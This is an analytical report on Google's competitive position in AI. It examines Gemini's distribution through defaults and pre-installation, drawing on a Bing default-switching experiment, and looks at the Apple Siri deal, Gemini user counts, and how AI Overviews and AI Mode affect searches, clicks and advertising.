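# Google's competitive position in AI: distribution, search integration and selling inference to existing customers

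## Google's AI business and its rivals: the background

Google is best known for its search engine. Search and related advertising supplied about half of its parent company Alphabet's $127.58 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Since 2023 Google has also sold generative AI models, which produce text, code or images on request. Gemini is the name of both its model family and its chatbot app. Google's closest competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are model-only developers, which sell AI models and applications built on them but own no large older platform. Microsoft and Facebook's owner, Meta, are more like Google. All three are incumbent platforms, with large bases of users or business customers that predate generative AI.

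Google's models have sometimes led the field and sometimes trailed it. Its other assets have been steadier, but it is unclear how much they help Google compete in AI, particularly whether they can make up for a weaker model.

### The layers of the industry

A chatbot's answer depends on several layers of products, which the industry calls a "stack". Chips do the arithmetic, and data centres house, power and cool them. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Developers sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests and receive answers for a fee. Applications such as ChatGPT let ordinary people use the model. The final layer is access to users through the search boxes, phones and office programs they already use.

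| Layer | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Own design (the TPU), plus Nvidia's | Mostly Nvidia's; own design with Broadcom | Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's | Own design, plus Nvidia's | Own design, plus Nvidia's |
| Data centres | Owns them; rents out capacity as Google Cloud | Rents most | Rents most, partly from Google | Owns them; rents out capacity as Azure | Owns them, mainly for its own use |
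| Models | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Own models, plus OpenAI's | Llama and its successors |
| APIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own and others' models | Minor; long gave Llama away for download |
| Applications | Gemini app, AI features in Search | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Meta AI |
| Access to users | Search, Chrome, Android, Gmail, YouTube | ChatGPT itself | Claude itself | Windows, Office | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |

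Google has its own products in every row. Microsoft comes close, though it has relied on OpenAI for its best models. Ramzanali and Thayer, writing on the competition-policy site ProMarket, trace a single query through Google's layers. Someone searching in Chrome on an Android phone reads an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its ordinary results. A Gemini model writes the summary, and Google Cloud runs that model on Google's own chips. Their description of the layers is sound, but their conclusion that this arrangement makes "long term competition with Google a Herculean effort" comes from advocates who want the courts to break Google up and have filed a brief in its search antitrust case.

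Google does not lead every layer in which it competes. Ramzanali and Thayer cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together earned 88% of API revenue in December 2025, with Google earning 21%. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore shared 67%, so at least one of them sold considerably more than Google, without chips, a cloud business or a search engine. Google also has business ties to both rivals. It is among Anthropic's largest investors and largest suppliers of computing, and it rents some computing to OpenAI.

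### From the transformer to Gemini 4

Google was early to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and had its first team in the field in 2011. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, puts the price at roughly $500 million, while Ramzanali and Thayer put it at $650 million. By 2015 an AI system was helping to order Google's search results. In 2017 eight Google employees published "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to the others. It does this for many words at once, which suits training on large numbers of chips. Because Google published the design, anyone could build on it, and practically every large language model now uses it, including those behind ChatGPT, whose "T"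 stands for "transformer".

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared an internal emergency, a "code red". Grant and Metz, who reported this for the *New York Times* that December, found that Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had reasons to hold it back. Chatbots mixed fact with invention, which could hurt a brand that people trusted for facts. A person who gets a complete answer also has little reason to click on an advertisement, and digital advertising had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved staff from research and from trust and safety onto new AI products. In 2025, in remarks quoted by Goldman, he said that the chatbot had still had too many faults and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway. The two accounts are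 compatible, but only the earlier one implies that a successful search business can slow a company down.

Google's recovery took three years. The first Gemini model came out in December 2023, and a public backlash over inaccurate images and text followed. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, did much better, and Google put it into Search and many other products the same day. On 1 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red of his own in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed this through people who knew of the memo. Altman wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and was prepared to delay advertising and autonomous agents to get it. ChatGPT still had far more users than Gemini, but Altman was reacting to how quickly Google was catching up.

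Google then lost ground again. In May 2026 Pichai said that the next major model would arrive in June, but it did not. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google for OpenAI in June (Stan, 2026, *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era*). In July Pichai told investors that the model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was in testing, but Google never released it. Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reported that the delays left Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Google also overhauled DeepMind, whose founder Demis Hassabis stepped aside as its head.

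Google unveiled Gemini 4 on 30 September 2026, nearly a year after Gemini 3. It first gave the top model, Argon, only to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026), then opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google blog, 2026). Carbon followed on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026) and the cheaper Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Reuters observed that in the months before the launch, Google talked less about having the most capable models and more about having cheaper ones.

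### Why every answer costs money

Price matters in this business because AI companies incur a cost every time someone uses a model. Training is very expensive but happens once for each model, while inference, which is running the trained model to produce an answer, costs money with every use.

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or parts of words; 100 tokens make about 75 words of English. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each round takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 200 billion operations for one token, and about 100 trillion for a 500-token answer. Each new answer, whether for another user or for the same user's follow-up question, uses more chip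 time and electricity.

Once a company has written an ordinary program such as a word processor, another copy costs almost nothing to deliver, and it runs on the buyer's own computer. A traditional web search costs its provider a little more, but each query mostly looks things up in an index the provider has already built. Companies that sold software of this kind could add a hundred million users and keep nearly all the extra revenue. With a chatbot, the provider's costs grow with the number of questions people ask. Google's wide reach is its great asset, but it is also a large expense if the new users bring in no money.

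Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that Google's model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. That is about 32 trillion tokens a day, so each dollar of cost per million tokens would add up to about $32 million daily. He added that Google remained "supply constrained", with customers wanting more computing than it could provide. Pichai, in *Q4 earnings call*, said that Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025. He gave no dollar figure, so the cost cannot be compared with rivals' costs, and growth in use of about four and a half times would cancel the whole saving.

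### Who profits from an invention

Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI built the first mass product on it. Business history has many such cases. In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece set out to explain why innovating companies so often earn little from their innovations while imitators, customers and suppliers do well.

Teece's leading example in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI developed it and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals had never run anything so complicated, and they needed training and servicing that EMI could not easily provide. General Electric and a smaller company, Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could take an EMI scanner apart and copy its essential features. EMI had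 lost its lead by 1978. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and that year the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover.

In Teece's account, two things decide such cases. One is appropriability, or how well patents, secrecy or technical difficulty protect an invention from copying. The other is who owns the complementary assets needed to turn the invention into sales, such as factories, service networks or distribution. Strong protection gives an inventor time to build or hire these assets. With weak protection, rivals soon offer much the same product, and the profit moves to whoever holds the assets they all need. Generic assets, such as an ordinary shoe factory, confer little power because anyone can get them. Specialised assets are hard to obtain by contract because the supplier would have to make an investment that is worthless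 if the deal fails. Teece names distribution as an asset that often becomes a bottleneck.

AI fits parts of this pattern well. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, listed AI among the "enabling technologies" whose pioneers usually keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied the same two concepts to generative AI and expected a few companies with tight control over complementary assets to dominate. It is less clear which assets count. *Going Headless?* (2026), a paper on specialised AI companies, classes computing power as generic, since anyone can rent it. That holds when there is spare capacity, but Pichai's remark about limited supply suggests there was none in 2026.

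ChatGPT's growth suggests that distribution does not decide everything. OpenAI had no search engine, phone or office software, yet ChatGPT had a billion monthly users by August 2026. This is consistent with Teece's theory that complementary assets are unimportant early in an industry's life, while companies still compete over what the product should be. They become critical once a standard design emerges and competition turns to price. It is hard to say whether AI has reached that stage. The chatbot looks like a settled design, but developers are now moving on to agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and these may reopen competition over design.

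Teece's condition is that imitation be easy. In Google's case, this means that distribution matters more when rival models are closer in quality. Suppose a user values Google's assistant at *G* and a rival's at *R*, and that going to the rival takes extra effort worth *d*. The user stays with Google as long as *R* − *G* is smaller than *d*. If the two are equally good, even a slight inconvenience is enough to keep the user with Google. If the rival is far better, being one tap closer is not enough. The outcome can differ by task, even for the same two models. Someone checking the boiling point of milk will hardly notice a difference in quality, while a programmer who works with a model all day will notice it and go to some trouble to get the better one.

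### The three claims

Part of *d* is what economists call a switching cost, the money, time or effort it takes to change supplier. Moving a bank account, for example, means redirecting a salary and standing payments. Customers can reduce this cost by multi-homing, which means using several competing products at once, as people do when they keep two taxi apps on their phone. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, found that business users of AI were using several providers, probably because earlier technologies had locked them in. A customer who already pays two suppliers can easily move work between them, which weakens any hold Google has.

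Vertical integration means owning successive stages of production, as when a café chain roasts its own beans. It can lower costs, since the chain doesn't pay a roaster's profit margin. It can also hurt competitors if rival cafés depend on the same roastery. Because Google owns every layer, both effects are possible.

The case that Google has an advantage in AI rests on three claims. The first is that people use Gemini because Google has put it on their phones and in their browsers and email. The Gemini app's one billion users are consistent with this, but also with people simply liking the app. Testing the claim requires seeing how usage changes when placement changes but the product stays the same.

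Search integration is a separate claim because Google is changing a product people already use instead of offering a new one. AI answers in Search should lead people to search more and keep them from leaving for a chatbot. Google gains financially only if the answers bring in more than they cost in inference and lost advertising clicks.

The third claim is about businesses. Google Cloud, whose revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, can sell inference to companies that already have contracts and store their data with it. If that relationship helps Google make sales, these companies should buy Gemini more often than similar companies on other clouds, even when a rival's model is equally good and costs the same.

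## Defaults and pre-installed products: how placement brings users

A default is the product a device or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. Searches typed into the address bar go by default to Google in Google's Chrome browser and to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in Microsoft's Edge. The clearest evidence on placement comes from search, where economists have changed people's default search engine without changing the search engines themselves. Testing the claim about Gemini would require the same kind of experiment.

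### From placement to habit

To become a regular user of a pre-installed app, a phone's owner has to notice it, find a reason to try it, judge how good it is, and then keep using it rather than return to what they used before. Some people drop out at every step. Placement helps most at the start, because people see the product without having to look for it. Whether they come back depends more on what they think of it, although a default can also keep people who would be happier with another product.

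*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users leave a default only if they are paying attention to the choice and expect the gain in quality to exceed the switching cost. The earlier comparison of Google's assistant with a rival's also weighed the gain in quality against the switching cost, but here the gain is the one the user expects, which may be mistaken.

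The authors assume that people know the quality of the product they already use but may be wrong about one they have never tried. They spread the switching cost over the time the user expects to benefit. If someone would pay $5 to avoid the one-off nuisance of changing a setting, and discounts the future by 1% a fortnight, the cost is about five cents a fortnight.

Some users never consider the choice. If a third of users are like this, and 3% of the others believe the alternative is worth the trouble, only 2% of all users leave. Users may stay with a default because changing it is a nuisance, because they never think about it, or because they wrongly expect the alternative to be worse. These reasons look the same from the outside, so distinguishing them requires an experiment.

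### Paying Google users to try Bing

In March and April 2024, Allcott and colleagues used Prolific, an online survey panel, to recruit American adults who searched on a desktop or laptop using Chrome or Edge. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them were Google users. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

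People in the active-choice group had to choose a default search engine and then received step-by-step help setting it. This removed the hassle of switching and the inattention, but did not change their beliefs about Bing. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing, and Bing's share of the group's searches rose from 0.7% to 1.9%. An earlier version of the paper, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), put the effect at 1.1 percentage points. Most Google users evidently stay because they think Google is better.

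That belief came partly from never having used Bing. The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks, then let them choose freely. For $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those who switched kept Bing when the payments stopped. Of the people who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of this group's searches, including those of people who had refused the money, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group, which had chosen without a paid trial of Bing.

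The researchers offered the last group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, after which they could switch back, and 81% accepted. Among those who kept to the agreement, Bing's share of searches was 66% after a week and still 46% after two months. When the researchers asked people why they were still using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort.

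Paying people $1 brought Bing's share to 31% during the two weeks, but paying them $25 brought it only to 74%. Many people were nearly indifferent between the two search engines, so a small advantage in placement can move large numbers of them, but it has little effect on the minority who are strongly attached to Google.

Allcott and colleagues also tested how far people respond to quality. For some people who had accepted $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page, so that the best links came last. People noticed and rated Bing lower. Yet its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 points, an imprecise estimate that is consistent with both no effect and a fall of up to 9 points.

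In a model fitted to these results, the switching cost is less than half a cent a fortnight, but 34% of users never reconsider their default. The model also predicts how Bing's share of American desktop search, initially 11%, would change under different conditions. The 2026 version gives somewhat smaller effects than the 2025 one.

| Scenario | Bing's gain, 2025 version | Bing's gain, 2026 version |
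|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays attention, knows Bing's true quality and can switch at no cost | 15 points | 13 points |
| Chrome users must pick a search engine when they install the browser | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 40 points | 39 points |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users must pick | 17 points | 15 points |

The difference comes mainly from the estimate of how much people learn by using Bing. The 2025 version estimated that two weeks of experience raised Bing's value to a Chrome user by 26 cents per fortnight, and the revision lowered this to 21 cents. Every scenario in which people gain experience with Bing therefore produces a smaller gain in the revision. The choice screen at installation doesn't give them that experience, and its effect is the same in both versions.

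Both versions imply that the Google default works mainly by keeping people from trying anything else, and that a default can leave users worse off. In the 2026 version, making Bing the default everywhere would cost each user an average of about $73 a year, because some people who strongly prefer Google would never get round to switching back.

The study's participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and the authors warn that switching may be harder on phones, which they could not test. Three of the five authors had previously worked at Microsoft Research, one had done litigation consulting for Google, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, whose work Allcott and colleagues cite, found similarly small effects from choice screens when Google had to offer a choice of search engine on Android phones in Europe.

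### Are chatbots like search engines?

A default search engine receives the queries that people already type into the address bar. A pre-installed chatbot app on the home screen is a much weaker form of placement, because it saves the phone's owner a download but they still have to decide to open it. Gemini comes closer to a search default where it answers a command that people already give, such as holding down a phone's side button or speaking to its voice assistant.

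People also use chatbots side by side, whereas the Google users in the experiment did 98% of their searches on Google before it began. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports a late 2025 poll of American registered voters in which about 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini, though these figures don't show how many used both. Someone with both apps on their phone can move a question from one to the other in seconds without changing a setting, but switching was already very easy in search. Using both products has a bigger effect on people's beliefs, because they know how the alternative performs.

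In chatbots, Google is also in the position that Bing held in search. Everyone knew Google, and Bing suffered because people had never tried it. ChatGPT became the familiar name in chatbots, and many people judged Google's early chatbots when they were poor. Gemini may therefore gain from placement as Bing did from the two-day default, by getting people to try a product they had underestimated. Placement will protect Google less later on, because a default that works by keeping people unaware of the alternative can do little when they already use ChatGPT.

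Search engines also change more slowly than AI models. The model in the experiment treats each search engine's quality as fixed, so two weeks of use is enough for people to learn it. AI models change every few months, so an opinion of Gemini formed in 2024 is about a different product. Placement gives Google repeated chances to correct an old impression, but it also lets users notice quickly when the product has fallen behind.

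The results from search therefore support a fairly narrow prediction. Many people should end up using Gemini where it takes over an action they already perform, and some will stay without having thought about it. If it is just another icon or button, placement should still lead many people to try it, but the quality of the answers should matter more. A trial that randomly changed the assistant on some people's phones and followed both groups for several months would measure the effect directly.

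### Where Google places Gemini

Google can put a chatbot in many widely used products. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), from its annual developer conference in May, counted 13 products with more than a billion users each, including five with more than three billion. Gemini is built into Android, Chrome, Search and Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail and Docs. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) listed Gemini in Chrome on Android phones, hands-free voice tools in Workspace, and the Pixel 11, a phone whose hardware Google designed for Gemini.

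The strongest placement is the voice assistant on Android, where Gemini has been replacing Google Assistant, the older program that sets alarms and answers spoken questions. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported in August that Assistant would shut down on Android phones and watches in September. Longtime Assistant users would then be talking to Gemini, whether or not they had wanted a chatbot. Their situation resembles that of the default-change group in the Bing experiment, except that nobody paid them and they could not switch back.

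However, Google does not control every Android phone, and it pays for some of its placement. The American Economic Liberties Project says in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) that Google has paid Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default AI assistant on its Galaxy phones. The group gives no amounts, and it is campaigning for a ban on such payments, which the court in the search case has so far allowed. The payments suggest that Google expects the default to bring in users who would not otherwise come. Google has good grounds to judge this because it has long bought search defaults, on which it spends about $26 billion a year, according to the figure Allcott and colleagues cite.

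### The agreement with Apple

Google's agreement with Apple has drawn the most attention, but it is a different kind of arrangement. In a joint statement that Google (2026) published on 12 January, the companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would build its next generation of models on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. Apple's models would run features including a more personal version of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant. Apple said it had chosen Google's technology "after careful evaluation" as the most capable foundation.

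Apple and Google did not disclose the terms of the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), which cited Bloomberg's earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* (2026) described reports that Apple would run a custom version of Gemini on its Private Cloud Compute servers, where Apple controls the data. Google does not receive iPhone owners' data under the deal, according to AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data* (2026).

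In January, Android Authority (2026) thought the new Siri might arrive that spring in iOS 26.4. Apple presented it in June instead, and Bhatia (2026) confirmed in *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* that it used Gemini-powered models. Apple released it to the public on 14 September with iOS 27, the yearly release of the iPhone's software, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). Apple calls it Siri AI. The assistant can take account of what is on the screen, the owner's messages and the calendar, and it has its own app, which keeps a history of conversations, according to Brome (2026) in *iOS 27 Intros Siri AI*.

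For Google, this is closer to selling a component than to placing a product. iPhone owners see Apple's name, open Apple's app and form a habit of using Siri. If the answers are good, Apple gets the credit, and it could in principle change suppliers later without its customers noticing. Google may also lose some users to Siri AI, since iPhone owners with a capable assistant already installed have less reason to download the Gemini app.

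Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year to be the default search engine, while Apple reportedly pays Google to use Gemini in Siri. The American Economic Liberties Project argues that Google is in effect subsidising Apple's use of Google's AI. The companies' wider relationship may well have influenced Apple, but the search payments began long before the Siri agreement, so their size is not evidence that Google used them to secure it. Apple said it chose Gemini for the quality of Google's models. If that is accurate, the agreement is evidence of the strength of Google's technology more than of its distribution.

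### What one billion users means

The Gemini app's reported audience has grown quickly. The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* reports 400 million monthly users in May 2025. Pichai (2025) reported more than 650 million for the third quarter of 2025, and SiliconANGLE put the figure at 750 million in February 2026 and 900 million at the May conference. Pichai reported 950 million in July, and Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reported more than 1 billion on 11 August.

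Pichai was still giving the Gemini app's user count as one billion in late October, Xinhua reported. In *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Rijo (2026) calculates that this was a gain of 350 million in a year. Google chooses when to report user numbers and rounds them, so the repeated figure cannot show whether growth slowed after August.

SiliconANGLE points out that Google has not explained how it defines a monthly active user. The programmer Willison (2026) inferred from a Google blog post that "Gemini app" means the Android and iPhone apps together with the Gemini website. The Next Web reads it the same way, which excludes people who use Gemini only in Gmail, Docs or AI Mode. AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, has a billion monthly users. A single use in a month is enough to be counted. The retirement of Google Assistant makes the definition more important,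 because someone who asks an Android phone to set a timer was an Assistant user in 2024 and may now be counted as a Gemini user without having changed their behaviour.

A monthly user count mostly measures how many people try a product, and those people may not come to rely on it. In a hypothetical case, one assistant comes installed on two billion phones, while another reaches only the 200 million people who sought it out.

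| Step | Pre-installed assistant | Assistant people look for |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2,000 million | 200 million |
| Notice it | 40%, or 800 million | 90%, or 180 million |
| Try it during the month | 15% of those, or 120 million | 50% of those, or 90 million |
| Become regular users | 20% of those, or 24 million | 50% of those, or 45 million |

The pre-installed assistant has ten times the reach and leads in monthly users by 120 million to 90 million. But it ends with little more than half as many regular users because it loses a larger share of its audience at every step. It would have to be on 3.75 billion phones to draw level through reach alone. The result is very sensitive to the last step, though. If the pre-installed assistant kept 46% of the people who tried it, which was Bing's share of searches after two months among those who had gone through with the two-day switch,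 it would finish ahead with 55 million regular users. Pre-installation can keep that many people if it makes the assistant a default they never get round to changing, but probably not if it only adds an icon they can ignore.

The last comparison of Gemini's daily and monthly use to include actual numbers is from early 2025. In *Google Reveals Gemini Has 350 Million Monthly Users*, da Costa reported figures from Google's antitrust case showing about 35 million daily users, or one in ten monthly users. Pichai said in July 2026 that daily users had tripled in a year, but he gave no starting figure. If the ratio was still one in ten when the app had 400 million monthly users, tripling would bring daily users to about 120 million, or some 13% of the 950 million monthly users in July 2026. That is a rough guess, but it suggests that most monthly users were not using Gemini every day.

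People seem to have begun using Gemini more intensively. Daily users tripled while monthly users rose by less than two and a half times. Pichai also reported in 2025 that queries to the Gemini app tripled from the second quarter to the third, faster than its audience was growing. ICAI's *Gemini's monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*, citing estimates from the market-research firm Sensor Tower, adds that the time people spent in the app each day rose in autumn 2025. These measures should have lagged behind the monthly count if Google had only been adding people who opened the app once by accident.

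Google has not published how many people subscribe to its AI plans, which cost $7.99 to $100 a month according to SiliconANGLE. In 2025 Pichai announced 300 million paid subscriptions, a figure sometimes mentioned alongside Gemini's audience. It covers all of Google's consumer services, so it isn't a count of Gemini's paying users. Pichai named YouTube Premium and Google One, which sells online storage among other things, as the main sources of growth.

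### How much of the growth came from placement

The iPhone offers a partial check on the effect of pre-installation, because Google cannot pre-install Gemini there. In August 2026, Google reported more than 100 million active Gemini users on Apple's mobile devices. The Next Web considers this the strongest number in the announcement, since these people chose to install the app themselves. It is evidence that Gemini has its own appeal, but these users make up only about a tenth of the total. The rest include people who sought out Gemini on the web or on Android, as well as those who found it already on their phones. Android phones also far outnumber iPhones. This split is consistent with placement playing a large role, but it isn't enough to measure the effect.

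Between August and November 2025, Gemini's monthly users rose by about 30%, against 5% or 6% for ChatGPT. Android, Chrome and Gmail already had enormous audiences, so their size alone cannot explain why growth picked up then. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had gone viral, which gave people a reason to open the app. The growth seems to have come from a better product combined with the reach Google already had.

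Between May and August 2026, the app grew from 900 million to a billion monthly users, even though Google's next major model was late. The Next Web concluded that distribution was solving Google's adoption problem faster than research was solving its capability problem. Of the user numbers, these best support the claim that placement brings users, because the growth came without a new flagship model. But Google also added a video generator to the app in May and later a personal agent, and either could have attracted users.

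The American Economic Liberties Project points to a longer rise in Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market, from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30% in the summer of 2026. It attributes the rise to payments and other tactics carried over from search. But Google also replaced a weak chatbot with a competitive one over the same months, so any explanation has to allow for both the tactics and the better product. The Bing experiment suggests how the two work together. Placement got people to try a product they would otherwise have passed over, and about a third of those paid to switch then chose to stay, while the rest went back to Google.

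## AI answers inside Google Search: usage, clicks and advertising revenue

Putting AI in front of users works best when it takes over something they already do, and billions of people already type questions into Google. AI Overviews appear above the ordinary results without anyone asking for them, while AI Mode replaces the list of results with a conversation. Google does not have to persuade anyone to open a new app. But it has more at risk in Search than with the Gemini app, because it sells most of its advertising on the results page that these answers push down or replace.

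### How Google makes an AI answer

Suppose someone asks which affordable family cars fit three child seats across the back. A traditional search engine looks up the words in its index, an organised copy of much of the web, and ranks the pages it finds. To produce an AI answer, a model first splits the question into narrower searches, a step Google calls "query fan-out". These might cover the width of back seats, the width of common child seats, parents' experiences and current prices. Google runs the searches at the same time and fetches the best pages for each from its index. A Gemini model receives the question and passages from those pages, and writes the answer. Google then adds links to some of the pages and, if the user seems likely to buy something, may add advertisements.

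Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that a custom Gemini model works alongside Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Fetched pages can be minutes old, so they can cover events after the model's training, which a chatbot working only from its parameters cannot do. The answer can still be wrong if the model misreads a page or relies on an inaccurate one.

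Google says it shows an AI Overview when the summary adds something to the ordinary results and Google has "high confidence" in its quality. It does not publish the thresholds or a list of the topics on which it withholds summaries.

OpenAI and Anthropic can match Google at writing answers with their own models, but they have to build or buy a search index, click records, and live data on shops and places. Building an index means copying hundreds of billions of pages and revisiting them as they change. A developer with enough money can do this or pay another search company for results. Click records are harder to get. If most people who search for an obscure error message skip the first two results and stay on the third, Google learns that the third is probably the useful one. A newcomer needs many searchers before it can learn this, particularly for rare queries. Live data is similarly hard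 to get because merchants update prices and opening hours where customers will see them.

The lack of these inputs has limited OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in Google's search antitrust case in April 2025 that OpenAI had asked to use Google's search results and that Google had refused. He also said that OpenAI was still years from answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. ChatGPT still grew enormously, partly because much of what people do with it, such as drafting a letter or fixing a program, doesn't need a search index. Google's inputs matter most for questions about recent events, nearby places and things to buy, and advertisers pay well to appear beside answers to the last two kinds.

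### How many people use the answers

Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users. AI Mode, which opened to everyone in the United States in May 2025, had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of that year, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. Google reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026) that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by May 2026 and that its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, which would be a more than sixteenfold increase over a year.

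These counts are a poor measure of preference. People see an AI Overview because Google put it there. Using AI Mode takes a deliberate step, but Google decides how easy that step is. In December 2025 it began testing a way for phone users to go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). Pichai said in July 2026 that Google had joined the two into one experience. Someone who taps to read more of a summary may therefore become an AI Mode user without intending to.

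AI Overviews have also spread to more searches. The Pew Research Center found them on 18% of the searches it recorded in March 2025, and one estimate for May 2026 put the share above 43%. Part of that difference may come from which searches were sampled. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that summaries appeared more often for longer queries, questions and full sentences, so a sample with many one-word searches will contain fewer summaries.

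### Do the answers lead people to search more?

Google has consistently said that AI answers lead people to search more. In a May 2025 post quoted by MediaPost, it said that AI Overviews were increasing use of Google by over 10% in large markets such as the United States and India, for the kinds of queries that show them. Pichai said in July 2026 that AI Mode was also increasing total queries. Xinhua reported that in October he credited AI with the fastest year-on-year growth in queries in five years.

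Google can measure whether a feature changes how often people search by withholding it from a random group of users, but it has not published such a comparison. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* that Google also did not give a number for the October growth rate.

Gadget Hacks also notes that Google did not say in its earnings remarks whether each follow-up in an AI Mode conversation counts as a separate query. Someone planning a holiday might once have made two searches and read four websites, but in AI Mode might ask six questions and visit none. If Google counts all six, queries have tripled even though the person has still planned only one holiday. The World Cup, which ran from June into July 2026, may also have contributed to the recent growth, since Pichai said that Search usage reached a record during the tournament.

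More queries also require more inference. Pichai said in July that software and hardware improvements had brought the cost of an AI Mode response to its lowest since launch, but he gave no figure. AI Mode queries had been more than doubling every quarter, so the total cost may still have risen.

### Clicks to websites

Website owners care more about clicks than about the number of searches. Pichai said in July 2026 that AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". Google said in March 2025 that it received more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 96 billion a week. If 43% of them show an AI Overview, Google produces some 41 billion summaries a week, and 2 billion clicks would be about one for every twenty summaries. Pichai's statement can therefore be true even if the great majority of AI answers lead to no visit.

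Pew studied the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. They clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of the Google results pages that had an AI summary, compared with 15% of those without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of those without.

At a rate of 1%, 41 billion summaries would yield about 400 million clicks a week, well short of "billions". Google may have made the links more prominent since March 2025, or AI Mode may supply many of the clicks. Google may also be counting clicks on ordinary results below a summary. The two figures cannot be reconciled without a definition of which clicks Google counts. According to MediaPost, Google said in reply to Pew that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day, but that figure covers all of Search.

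A simple comparison like Pew's can mislead because Google chooses which searches get a summary, and it may choose those that people would have abandoned quickly anyway, such as a question about the boiling point of milk. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* partly corrects for this by adjusting for the length and form of the query and for differences between people. In its statistical model, the odds that a user clicks on a result are roughly half as high with an AI Overview, and the odds that the session ends are about 60% higher. The effect on clicks is a little weaker for longer queries. For questions, the odds that the session ends rise by only about 18%, perhaps because Google was already answering many simple questions on the results page with a short extract. The adjustment cannot account for every difference between searches, and the paper draws on the same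 month of browsing as Pew, so it adds little independent confirmation.

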